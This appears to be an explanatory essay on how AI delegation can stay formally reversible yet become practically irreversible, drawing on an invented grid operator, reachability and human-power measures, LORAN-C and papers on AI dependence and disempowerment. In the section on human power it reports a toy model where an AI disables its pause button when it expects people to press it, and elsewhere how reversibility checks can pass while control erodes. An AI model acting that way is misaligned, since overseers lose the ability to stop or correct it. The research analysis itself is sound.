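# Options that stay formally open but are closed in practice by dependence and lock-in

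## What does it mean for an option to be open on paper but closed in practice?

An option is open on paper but closed in practice when law, contract and technology still allow people to take it, but those people no longer have the skill, staff, money or alternatives they would need. Economists, engineers and political philosophers have studied versions of this problem, mostly under other names. The problem matters for artificial intelligence because organisations may hand important work to AI systems, assuming they can take it back.

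Suppose a regional grid operator hands dispatch to an AI system. Dispatch means deciding, minute by minute, which power plants run and how hard, so that supply matches demand. The operator keeps a contractual right to resume manual control at 30 days' notice. In the first year it could do so, because the dispatchers who ran the grid last winter are still on the payroll and could fill every shift within the month. By the sixth year the contract is the same, but most of the dispatchers have retired or taken other jobs. Nobody hired replacements because there was nothing for them to do, and the few dispatchers who remain have not balanced a grid by hand for years. The managers could still give notice, but 30 days later they would have almost nobody who could run the grid.

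*Formal reversibility* means that law, contract and technology permit people to undo a decision, and the operator has it in both years. *Practical reversibility* means that named people could undo the decision within a stated time, at a cost they could bear, with the staff and other resources they would have at that time. If the managers give notice six years after signing, the staff list from the day of signing is irrelevant. *Foreclosure* is the loss of practical reversibility while formal reversibility remains. Nobody in the example ever decided on foreclosure; it resulted from leaving vacancies unfilled, each time as a sensible saving.

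### Why evaluators turn to reversibility

Suppose that the *planner*, the AI system that proposes a plan, is far better at running grids than the *evaluator*, the people or institution that judge the plan. The evaluator then can't work out for itself whether the plan will turn out well, but it can still ask whether it could undo the plan if things went badly. That question looks easier because answering it requires knowledge of the evaluator's own laws, staff and equipment, while judging the outcome requires predicting a world that the planner models better.

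A *reversibility check* is a test an evaluator uses to accept or reject a plan based on whether people can undo its effects. Some checks are legal reviews, some are engineering tests, and researchers have also proposed mathematical ones that measure which earlier states remain reachable. The economic reason for running them is *option value*, the gain people expect from being able to decide later, when they know more. A family that rents for a year in a new city before buying a house pays a year's rent but learns about the city before committing. An evaluator facing a planner it cannot second-guess has a similar reason to wait, because it will learn much about the plan only after adopting it.

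A formal right to undo a decision has no option value if nobody can use it, however well it is drafted. It may also do harm, because an evaluator that counts on that right will accept plans it would otherwise have refused.

### Five conditions for a usable option

Whether the hypothetical operator could take dispatch back depends on five conditions, all of which must hold on the day it wants to act.

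| Condition | What it requires | Year one | Year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | The right to withdraw the system, and access to the controls that do so | The 30-day clause | The same clause |
| Ability to act | People who know how to do the work | Full shifts of practised dispatchers | A few former dispatchers, out of practice |
| A working alternative | Equipment, data and procedures for doing the work without the system | Manual consoles in good order | Old consoles and a manual for a grid that has since changed |
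| An affordable cost | A bill that the people deciding can bear | Some overtime | Recruitment, new equipment and a risk of blackouts during the handover |
| Enough time | Completion before the harm that prompted the withdrawal | Within the notice period | More than a year to train new shifts |

A licence and a written manual can be kept for decades, but much of what a practised dispatcher does depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. An auditor reading the files may therefore find little evidence of *deskilling*, the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine takes it over.

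A system's *fallback* is the people, equipment and procedures that would do the work if the operator withdrew the system. It includes both people's ability to do the work and a working alternative to the system, which should be listed separately because either can fail alone. Dispatchers cannot run a power grid if their consoles are dead, or if they have new consoles they cannot read.

Cost and time trade off against each other and against everything else in the table. Given three years and enough money, the operator could hire, train and rebuild, so very few organisational options are absolutely closed. A claim that an option is open is therefore incomplete unless it includes for whom, by when and at what price. The deadline should also depend on the harm, not the contract. Even in year one, the clause works only for a planned withdrawal. If the managers want the AI system out because it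 is mishandling a cold snap this week, 30 days is too long, and the clause would fail them unless they could act before the 30 days ran out.

An evaluator running a formal check typically reads the contract, confirms that the law allows withdrawal, and perhaps watches an engineer disconnect the system on a test rig. These steps all concern the operator's authority to withdraw. The check would give the same result in year six as in year one, which is a good reason to doubt that it measures what the evaluator cares about. Everything else in the table depends on payrolls, training, spare equipment and budgets, which change while the contract stays the same. To learn about them, the evaluator would need something closer to an *exit drill*, in which the operator withdraws the system for a time and the fallback does the work.

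Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of how AI could contribute to human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. In discussing why an off switch may not be enough, they argue that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it lacks a workable alternative. For them, the test is "whether delegation remains reversible in practice", and a nominal right of withdrawal is not enough to show that it does.

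They also list six factors that shape people's capacity to intervene: whether they can locate the process, whether they can observe what it does, whether they have effective authority, whether they can isolate the relevant components, how far important functions depend on the system, and whether an independent fallback exists. Locating and observing fall outside the five conditions, which concern an operator that has already decided to withdraw, but the other four factors fit. An operator with a perfect fallback could meet all five conditions and still not withdraw because it doesn't know that anything is wrong.

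The word "independent" in their list also matters, because a second copy of the same AI system is a poor alternative if the first is withdrawn for a flaw that both share.

Sienicki and Sienicki present no data and call their list uncalibrated, so the paper supports the distinction without showing how often foreclosure happens. They don't treat foreclosure as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, experienced staff and well-rehearsed transitions can all make stopping easier. Their larger worry is permanent disempowerment, which they define as the permanent loss of realistic means of restoring human influence. Foreclosure is a far weaker claim, because the year-six operator cannot recover in 30 days but probably could in a few years.

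### Formal and real freedom

Political philosophers have long argued about the difference between having a right and having the power to use it. Amartya Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) contrasts negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people or the state, with positive freedom, what a person can actually choose to do or achieve. A poor and hungry man may have full negative freedom if nobody has stopped him from looking for work or a higher wage. Sen cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought that being free to do something means nothing to a person without the means to do it, and that the practical question is "one of power".

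His starkest evidence comes from famines. He reports that many of the major modern ones struck when food was relatively plentiful, and some when supply was at its peak. Particular groups, such as landless labourers and fishermen, lost the means to obtain food even though the system of legal rights worked as before and no one had violated those rights.

Sen's own measure is *capability*, a person's freedom to choose among the things she is able to do or be. He illustrates it with two people who own identical bicycles, one of whom cannot ride because of a disability. Similarly, the year-six operator formally has an option but cannot use it in practice.

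The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs draws a similar distinction in arguing for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every adult without conditions. He writes in Boston Review (2000) that people are formally free when a well-enforced structure of property rights, including each person's ownership of herself, protects them. The real value of that liberty depends on the resources a person can command to use it. His 1995 book *Real Freedom for All* sets out three requirements for a free society, which Gough's review, *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), restates as enforced rights, self-ownership, and the greatest possible opportunity for each person to do whatever she might want to do. The third requirement distinguishes real freedom from formal freedom. In a later Brussels Times article, *Yes, freedom! But true freedom, freedom for all*, Van Parijs quotes an earlier source,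 an 1845 passage by the French socialist Louis Blanc, who held that freedom lies in the power to exercise one's faculties as well as in the right to do so.

These theories are about what a society owes to persons, and justice doesn't entitle a grid operator to a fully staffed control room. But the structure of the argument still applies, and the two philosophers' difference in emphasis is useful. Van Parijs stresses resources, and the year-six operator may have plenty of them. Sen objects to measuring freedom by holdings of goods or income, because people differ in what they can do with the same holdings. An operator with a large budget and no dispatchers illustrates Sen's point, at least for the next 30 days.

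Sen and Van Parijs both think formal rights have value. Sen allows that violations of negative freedom may deserve special attention, and Van Parijs wants to expand opportunity only within the limits of everyone's formal freedom. An exit clause has value for a grid operator too, because an operator without one would have to win back permission as well as staff.

### What foreclosure is not

Foreclosure differs from physical irreversibility. When a species goes extinct, no budget or training programme available today can bring it back, so the loss is irreversible both formally and in practice. The year-six operator faces no such barrier to resuming manual dispatch. An evaluator who looked only for permanent physical losses could therefore approve the operator's plan and still be applying that standard correctly.

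It also differs from contented use, in which people could leave and choose not to. Suppose a second invented operator renews its AI contract every year but has kept full shifts of dispatchers practised at the work. Its renewals look exactly like those of the operator that has lost its staff. *entitlements and capabilities* (2021), a discussion of Sen's ideas, distinguishes fasting from starving in a similar way, by considering whether a person is able to be adequately nourished and not only whether she is. Usage figures and renewal rates record who stayed, but they are weak evidence about who could have left.

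Economists who use standard consumer theory, as Sen describes it, would also miss the difference, because they judge a set of options by the one the consumer picks. If every option disappeared except the one she would have chosen anyway, they would count her as well off as before. Sen replies that she may have lost freedom even though her choice is the same. He treats whether that loss harms her interests as a separate question, which depends partly on whether having choices is valuable in itself.

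We don't need to settle that question for the grid. The verdict of "no loss" rests on the assumption that people know which option is best and that it will stay best, and an evaluator that cannot judge the planner's outcomes cannot assume either. If the AI system might turn out to be the wrong choice, losing the alternative is a loss even to someone who values options only for the results they bring.

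Satisfaction is not a much better guide. Sen describes a disabled person who has accepted his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies. His contentment is real, but it hides the fact that he cannot move about freely. Managers who praise the AI system in year six may do so because it is excellent, because they have stopped thinking about how they would manage without it, or both, and it would be hard to tell which from a survey. An operator that is delighted with a system may never find out that it could not leave it.

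### Terms for how a choice takes hold

Economists and historians of technology use several terms for choices that are hard to leave. *Lock-in* is a state in which leaving a choice requires more than the people who made it can or will give up, even if a better choice exists. A *switching cost* is what a user must spend or give up once to move to an alternative, such as the operator's bill for training new dispatchers. A *sunk cost* is past spending that no later decision can recover, such as the price of installing the AI system. A *network effect* is a rise in a system's value to each user as more others use it, which the operator would experience if neighbouring grids adopted the same system and exchanged schedules through it. *Path dependence* means that present outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, including small ones. For example, if a large group of dispatchers had retired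 the year before the handover instead of the year after, the operator would have had to train successors, and some of them might still be there in year six.

Lock-in is the broader term because its definition includes the words "can or will pay". An operator that could afford to leave but won't pay is locked in, yet it keeps its practical reversibility. An operator that could not raise the money, or could not find the dispatchers in time at any price, has suffered foreclosure. Both will keep renewing the contract, so an outsider would need to see their accounts and staff rosters to tell them apart.

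## How can a plan pass a reversibility check and still be hard for people to undo?

A plan can pass a reversibility check as long as some route back exists, even if the people concerned could not take it themselves. The route may require help from the AI system they want to get rid of, or more time or money than they have.

Mathematical checks show the problem most clearly, because their inventors wrote down exactly what each one measures and a reader can work out which plans would pass. The best-specified ones come from research on *side effects*, the unwanted changes an AI system causes while doing its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that should carry a box across a room without breaking vases. Nobody can list in advance everything such a robot should leave alone, so their method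 subtracts a general penalty from the reward that the AI system, or *agent*, earns for its task:

reward − β × deviation

The deviation measures how far the world has moved from some *baseline* state, and β sets how much that counts. With a suitable β, the agent gains nothing by breaking a vase to save a few seconds but still gains by breaking eggs to make an omelette. An evaluator could also use the deviation as a pass-or-fail check, rejecting any plan that exceeds a limit.

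### Reachability and relative reachability

Take two states of the world, x and y, where a state is everything the model records about the world at one moment. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. For each policy the agent could follow, let N be the number of steps it needs to get from x to y. Raise a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1, to the power N, and average over the chance events that affect N. The *reachability* of y from x is the highest average that any policy achieves:

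R(x; y) = max over policies of E[g^N]

Reachability, R, is 1 if the agent is already at y, falls the longer the agent takes to get there, and is 0 if no policy ever gets there. In the undiscounted form, where g is 1, the time taken doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

The obvious deviation measure is 1 − R, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But a single irreversible act pushes it to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which covers every state the model contains. For each state, they measure how much less reachable it is from the agent's current state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero. The deviation is the average of these losses over all states.

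### Attainable utility

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced states with reward functions. A reward function gives points for what happens, and its *attainable utility* is the number of points the agent could expect to collect from now on if it pursued that function as well as possible. The deviation adds up the changes in attainable utility over a set of reward functions. Gains count as well as losses. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

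Attainable utility is nearly the same measure as relative reachability if each state gets its own reward function, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else.

### Tests in very small worlds

The early tests used *gridworlds*, small simulated grids of squares that an agent moves around. Krakovna and colleagues built or borrowed several, each designed to elicit one kind of bad behaviour.

In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that a belt was carrying to its destruction. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the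 vase back on the belt. A *stepwise* baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, fixed both problems. A third world contained a box that the agent could push into a corner, where it would get stuck. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties prevented this, but the simple 1 − R penalty did not.

Attainable utility also did well with randomly generated reward functions, which is surprising because these contain no information about what the designers want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reprints an abstract reporting that variants of the method compared favourably with one that preserves reachability. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a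 grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. The agent needed only one random reward function to complete its tasks while avoiding many side effects. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extended the method to arbitrary scoring functions and tuned the strength of the penalty during use, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Those guarantees would cover lost skills only if somebody counted them as undesirable.

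The early experiments are good evidence about objects such as vases and boxes, but they included no people who could forget how to do a job. Their designers wanted to limit side effects in small environments, and Krakovna and colleagues say that they don't offer a complete solution and that exact relative reachability isn't tractable beyond gridworlds. These limits aren't a fault in the measures for their intended use, but they become a problem when an evaluator uses the measures, or the intuition behind them, to judge whether people could take work back.

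### The same grid with two very different scores

Suppose an evaluator applies reachability to the invented grid operator in year six, counting each day as one step and setting g at 0.99. The evaluator checks whether the operator can return to manual control, in which people at the consoles issue the dispatch instructions and supply matches demand. The AI system could reach this state in one day by switching on the consoles and coaching whoever sits at them through every instruction. Without the AI system, the operator would need 400 days to recruit and retrain dispatchers.

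| Who restores manual control | Days | Score with g = 0.99 | Undiscounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system, coaching the staff | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Staff alone, if they could do it within the notice period | 30 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Staff alone, after recruitment and retraining | 400 | 0.018 | 1 |

The standard reachability formula gives 0.99 because it takes the maximum over the agent's policies, and the agent here is the AI system. For the operator, reachability is closer to 0.018. Without discounting, the two values are the same.

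### The AI system may be the one doing the reversing

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call measures such as relative reachability and attainable utility *indexical*, meaning that they track changes in the agent's own ability to attain things. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, likewise object that both measures quantify, from the agent's perspective, what its actions rule out, and do not measure human capability.

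Who has to undo a change hardly matters for a vase, because if the robot cannot mend the glass, probably nobody in the room can. It matters a great deal for dispatch, because distrust of the AI system is one of the main reasons an operator would want manual control back, and an operator that distrusts the system cannot rely on it to coach its staff.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state can remain reachable even when other agents do all the work of getting there. A measure of reachability therefore stays the same if an assistant steadily reduces a person's influence without cutting off any states.

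The score can also rise as AI systems become more capable, even if people become less able to undo the systems' plans. Suppose an early version of the dispatch system would need 30 days to restore manual control and a later version would need one. The score rises from 0.74 to 0.99, although the operator has the same staff and is probably more dependent on the system than before.

The 0.99 is sometimes the right number. An operator that is replacing a system that works well with a cheaper one can accept a month of coaching from the old system without much worry. An evaluator therefore has to know why people might want to withdraw before deciding whose policies the maximum should cover.

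### Human skill may be missing from the state description

A state contains only the variables that someone put into the model. An engineer modelling the grid would record which plants are running, how heavily each line is loaded and whether the control switch is set to manual or automatic. If the model has no variable for what the dispatchers know, a grid with forty practised dispatchers and a grid with forty novices are the same state, so the measured loss would be zero even if the operator lost all its skills.

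Random reward functions don't solve this problem, because a reward function can score only what the model includes. If the model leaves out a skill, even a thousand cleverly generated reward functions can't measure it.

Adding the missing variable, dispatchers' skill, to the model helps. Once the model distinguishes practised dispatchers from novices reading instructions off a screen, even the AI system cannot reach the state with practised dispatchers in a day, unless it can train people that fast. But much of a dispatcher's skill is tacit, so the modeller has to use a proxy, such as hours of recent practice.

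Averaging can also hide the loss of an important option. Suppose the model contains 1,000 states, one of which is manual control by practised staff. If the reachability of that state falls from 0.99 to 0.018 while nothing else changes, relative reachability shows a loss of about 0.001, which any reasonable limit would allow. Krakovna and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that people value some states much more than others and suggest weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but an evaluator who already knows that manual control deserves a large weight has already noticed what matters most.

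### Time and cost may not count

Undiscounted reachability gives a plan the same score whether undoing it would take one day, 400 days or 40 years. There is still a good reason to use it. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so an undiscounted penalty that counts only losses doesn't apply. The agent therefore has no penalty to offset and no reason to put the vase back. In the vase tests, these undiscounted penalties worked well where the discounted ones failed, at least with the baseline in which the agent had never acted.

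The discounted form penalises slow reversal, heavily in the grid example, but the size of the penalty depends on the discount factor g. With g at 0.99 a day, a 400-day recovery scores 0.018, while at 0.9999 a day it scores 0.96. The right value depends on how long the operator can wait, which may be a few hours for a failing dispatch system in winter. An evaluator who takes g from a textbook or from the planner is accepting someone else's assumption about that wait.

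Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that discounted reachability accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for the money lost or damage done along the way. If the agent can reach a state in one step, the formula treats it as close by, even if getting there causes enormous losses. An operator that could resume manual control tomorrow by blacking out a city for the day would score 0.99. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such losses, which would bring the measure closer to practical reversibility, but somebody would still have to decide how much loss the people affected could bear.

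### Small losses can pass one at a time

Suppose an evaluator rejects any step that removes more than 2% of the operator's remaining ability to run the grid by hand. The planner proposes 200 steps over six years, such as leaving one vacancy unfilled or cancelling one training day, and each removes 1% of the ability that remains. Every step passes, but at the end the operator has 0.99^200, or about 13%, of its original ability.

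The stepwise baseline makes this mistake easy because it compares each state only with what would have happened without the latest action. It works better in its intended use as a running penalty, since the agent is then penalized for all 200 losses, which add up to 87% of the original ability. But each penalty is small, and a planner that saves a salary with each step may still judge every step worthwhile. A pass-or-fail limit on single steps doesn't even track the total loss.

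An evaluator can compare year six with year one, and for this purpose probably should. But as an objective for an agent, the starting-state baseline penalises changes that other people made for good reasons, which is how it led to the confiscated sushi. A baseline in which the agent never acted also has a drawback over long periods. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent with a reason to reverse changes it made long ago may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on those changes. If neighbouring grids had spent six years arranging their schedules around the AI system, a sudden return to the old arrangement would hurt them too.

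Dependence also undermines the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee itself. A grid operator in year six is in a similar position. If the AI system did nothing, the grid would fail, so almost any action looks harmless compared with a blackout. In year one, when practised dispatchers were ready to step in, the same comparison would have set a much stricter standard.

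### Measuring what people can do

One proposed fix is to measure people's abilities instead of the agent's. The older version of this is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. A person's empowerment is the highest possible *mutual information* between her actions and the states that follow, or the most an observer could learn about the outcome from knowing what she did. A person with four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four lead to the same outcome, she has none, even if other outcomes remain possible in principle.

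Yang and colleagues used a variant of empowerment that drops the maximum and measures the information in what people actually do. They placed three characters on a 5-by-5 grid: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with her own goals. The assistant could move boxes, and in one condition it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. They compared the bystander's empowerment beside this assistant with her empowerment beside one that acted at random. They tested eight combinations of ability and training objective on 100 random layouts each. Depending on the combination, the bystander had less empowerment beside the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts.

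Both extremes came from the condition with freezing, where an assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, and one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%. The outcome depended heavily on what the researchers had trained the assistant to do, and greater ability did not always lead to more disempowerment. The bystanders were simple path-planners that never learned or forgot anything. The experiment is evidence that helping one party can make another lose influence, but it provides little evidence about dependence in the person being helped.

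Empowerment can miss foreclosure because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, it doesn't change if a person loses one reachable state and gains another. An operator that lost manual dispatch and gained a new forecasting option could score the same as before.

### Human power as the ability to attain goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) count goals instead of bits of influence. In their 2026 paper, they refine the measure and define it in two steps.

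The first step takes each goal a person might have, where a goal is a set of states she might want, and computes how likely she is to attain it, with a discount for delay. If she is already in such a state the value is 1. Otherwise it is a discount factor times the value she can expect at the next step, given how people with that goal would behave and how the AI system will behave. The second step raises each of these values to a power greater than 1, adds them up over all possible goals, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

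human power = log₂ of the sum of (attainment)^ζ

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of eight separate goals they choose has 3 bits. The exponent ζ gives more weight to outcomes that can be achieved reliably. With ζ at 2, the preferred value, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses is worth nothing.

Unlike reachability, this calculation uses a model of what people would actually do, including their limits, and takes no maximum over the AI system's policies. In the 2025 version, people sometimes follow habit and otherwise choose imperfectly, with a parameter for how reliably they pick the better action. They also hold beliefs, possibly mistaken, about how others will behave. The reliability parameter can vary by state, so a modeller could give out-of-practice dispatchers a lower value than practised ones.

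These limits affect how many options the AI system should offer. A system that maximised empowerment in the information-theoretic sense would offer people as many as it could. Heitzig and Potham show that their system would stop at roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β is the reliability parameter, because beyond that point people would make so many mistakes that further choices would reduce what they could attain. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, it would stop at about 19.

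The experimental support is limited. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated robot and human in a gridworld with a locked door that the human could not open. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The 2026 paper adds proofs and toy models but leaves large-scale testing to later work.

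Even the successful test shows that the measure is far from capturing practical reversibility. The robot gave the human power by opening a door, and the human would keep that power if the robot left because the door would stay open. Dispatch would not persist in the same way, because somebody has to do it again every minute.

The formula includes the AI system's own behaviour, so its continuing help counts as human power. The year-six operator, who can get almost anything it wants from the grid as long as the AI system cooperates, would score very well. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest that the AI system plan as though it might stop working at any step, with a probability high enough for the failure to fall within its planning period. A plan that leaves people helpless without the system would then lose points for all the time they might spend without it. Heitzig and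 Potham expect this change to discourage dependence but have not tested it.

Without that change, dependence can make withdrawal harder. In a toy model with a pause button, Heitzig and Potham find that the AI system would generally leave the button working, but not if pausing would reduce people's power too much or if they seemed too likely to press it. In their example, people have 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system keeps the button working only if it expects them to press it less than about once in every eleven opportunities. A larger gap between the two power levels lowers that threshold, so the people who depend most on the system would be the first to lose the button. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is a fault, since the system disables the button only when doing so increases human power as they measure it, but an evaluator who cares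 about reversibility should count it as one.

A reversibility check also depends on an accurate model of the humans. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. In the grid example, assuming that dispatchers could retrain in 40 days instead of 400 would raise the operator's score from 0.018 to 0.67. The true retraining time depends on how fast unused skills fade and how quickly people recover them, and the planner may be the only party with a detailed estimate. An evaluator who accepts that estimate is relying on the planner, which the check was meant to avoid.

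### An exit clause that somebody checks only for existence

Most organisations will never compute reachability. They look for an exit clause instead. A lawyer who confirms that the grid operator's contract contains one has in effect run the undiscounted check, which tests whether the operator can go back but ignores how long that would take.

The 30 days in the clause come from a negotiation with the supplier and have no connection to how long dispatchers take to retrain. If the operator's managers use the clause without checking anything else, it could leave the operator worse off than having no clause, because the supplier would switch the system off with 370 days of recruitment and retraining still to go. A better clause might oblige the supplier to keep the system running during a handover, or require a regular exit drill.

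## Why is it costly to withdraw a system that runs essential services?

Withdrawing a system that runs an essential service is costly mainly because other people have arranged their work around it. The operator also has to pay for staff and equipment, but that may be the smaller part of the cost. The cost builds up through a series of decisions, most of which look like good management at the time.

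In the invented grid, the operator at first keeps its human dispatchers and pays for both them and the AI system. After eighteen months in which the dispatchers haven't issued an instruction, a fully staffed control room looks like a waste of money, and as long as the AI system works well, nobody has evidence to the contrary. The operator cuts the night shift and later stops maintaining the old consoles.

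Meanwhile, other organisations adapt to the new service. The AI system can revise its instructions every few seconds, so a battery company builds sites that make money by charging and discharging many times an hour. A factory sells its backup generator because the supply has become steadier. The grid operator may not know about either decision.

The volume of work grows too. Suppose that a shift of eight dispatchers could issue 240 instructions an hour, and that the grid needed 150 before the handover. With thousands of batteries and rooftop solar panels to coordinate, it now needs 6,000, so manual dispatch would take 200 people per shift. An operator could therefore keep its staff fully skilled and still be unable to return to manual dispatch, unless it could also make the grid simpler again.

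Once an AI system runs essential services, stopping it would stop those services. The operator would have to pay to rebuild a fallback, and everyone else would bear losses until it was ready. Those losses would grow each day and fall largely on people who had no say in handing the services over to the system. An evaluator who considers only whether the operator could afford to withdraw will miss these losses.

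Some of the harm from withdrawal is the loss of a benefit. If withdrawal only returned the factory to its earlier, less steady supply, the factory would be no worse off than if the AI system had never existed. But the factory has sold its generator, so withdrawal would leave it worse off than before. This second kind of loss is the better reason to worry about a plan, because withdrawing any service worth adopting would probably cause the first kind.

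### What an hour without the system can show

An organisation that gets through an hour without its AI system has shown that it can delay work for an hour, but not that it could manage without the system permanently. Suppose an insurance office receives 100 claims an hour, day and night, and its staff can process 60 an hour by hand. After a three-hour outage it has a backlog of 120 claims, which the AI system could probably clear the same day. After 30 days without the system, the backlog would be 28,800 claims and still growing.

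Staff will also work late and customers will put up with delays when they expect the system to return, but neither will do so for months. Electricity dispatch is even harder to maintain without the system, because a grid cannot put demand in a queue. It has to rely on reserves such as batteries, which run down.

An operator can plan a permanent withdrawal over two years and give its customers time to buy generators, whereas outages come without warning. A damaging short outage therefore doesn't prove that permanent withdrawal is impossible. An organisation's ability to cope with permanent withdrawal depends on whether it can build replacement capacity before its reserves run out, and a short outage mostly tests the reserves.

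### Satellite navigation and the closure of LORAN-C

Satellite navigation shows how a country can close a fallback while growing more dependent on the main system. US Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast precise time signals. A receiver uses the arrival times of several signals to calculate both its position and the exact time. Mobile networks use that time to synchronize their base stations, and grid operators use it to align measurements from distant substations. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so even a cheap jammer can block them locally.

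Many of these users have their own accurate clocks, which keep good time for hours or days after the GPS signal disappears and then drift. They can therefore keep working through a short interruption without a replacement for GPS.

LORAN-C was an older navigation system that used powerful radio stations on the ground. A ship compared the arrival times of pulses from different stations and could typically find its position to within a quarter of a nautical mile. GPS was far more accurate, but LORAN-C signals were much stronger and harder to jam.

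A study for the US Department of Transportation warned in 2001 that transport was coming to depend on GPS and needed backups. In February 2008 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would adopt an improved version of LORAN, called eLoran, as a national backup. A year later a new administration called LORAN-C obsolete and proposed closing it, expecting to save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. Congress allowed the closure provided that the Coast Guard certified that navigators no longer needed LORAN-C and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need it as a backup for GPS. Both did so, and the Coast Guard switched off the US signals on 8 February 2010.

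The Coast Guard then began to take down the towers. In 2014 Congress told it to stop while the government considered whether it needed the remaining towers for a backup to GPS. In 2018 Congress required the Department of Transportation to establish a ground-based timing backup within two years, if money was available. The department had not done so by the December 2020 deadline. It had tested equipment from 11 companies, and in January 2021 it reported that a mix of technologies would work better than any single system. When the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into alternatives to GPS in March 2025, the country still had no national ground-based backup. Britain, which ended its eLoran navigation service in 2015, announced new funding for eLoran in November 2025.

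No law prevented the United States from rebuilding LORAN-C, and it could have afforded to over several years, but it has not done so. Over that period, its position is one of lock-in. But if GPS failed tomorrow, no budget would produce a network of transmitters, and receivers to use them, within a week. On that deadline, the closure of LORAN-C looks much more like foreclosure.

Leaving the backup unbuilt may still have been reasonable. In 2019, the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS would cost the US economy about $1 billion a day. In 2021, researchers at RAND, another research institute, argued that many users already had alternatives or could adapt, so the losses would be smaller and an expensive national backup would be hard to justify. The estimates differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about how well users would cope, which is hard to know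 before an outage.

Europe, Russia and China now run their own satellite navigation systems, and many receivers use several at once. This helps if one operator's satellites fail, but much less against a jammer, because all these systems broadcast faint signals on the same or nearby frequencies.

### Four accounts of dependence on AI

Four recent papers argue that societies could come to depend on AI in a similar way, but they differ about what people would lose.

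In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national security policy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry most that withdrawing AI could make essential infrastructure collapse. They expect firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions to fall behind firms that accept it. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, other firms need more AI to keep up. Systems that began by writing emails end up running supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Eventually nobody can separate the infrastructure from AI without that risk, and the off switch becomes too harmful to use. They stress that a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions" to save time or money can lead to this, without any seizure of power.

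They call the result "irreversible entanglement", but they describe a scenario and don't measure how quickly the costs rise. Their comparison with power grids, which societies cannot shut off without immense costs, also supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because depending on a service doesn't by itself mean losing control of it. Countries have depended on electricity for generations while still regulating the companies that supply it and requiring hospitals to keep generators.

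Barnett (2026) is slightly less pessimistic in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates societal dependence as difficult to reverse, and reserves "almost impossible" for developments such as the release of catastrophically dangerous models. He also thinks that dependence and the political influence of AI companies would make each other worse. He proposes banning the training of more powerful systems while letting people keep using existing ones. This would make restraint less disruptive for services that already rely on AI, but it would not help a grid operator that has a problem with its current system.

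*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on influence. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them content, and a firm that needs its employees has to take a strike seriously. As AI replaces human labour, people lose this leverage, even if no service fails. The paper calls this relative disempowerment when it happens while the economy grows and people remain well off in absolute terms.

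They also describe *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which people stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect a machine to take over the work. In the grid example, young engineers might stop applying for dispatcher training once the operator announced its plan. The supply of people able to take over from the AI system would then start to shrink before the system was even in use.

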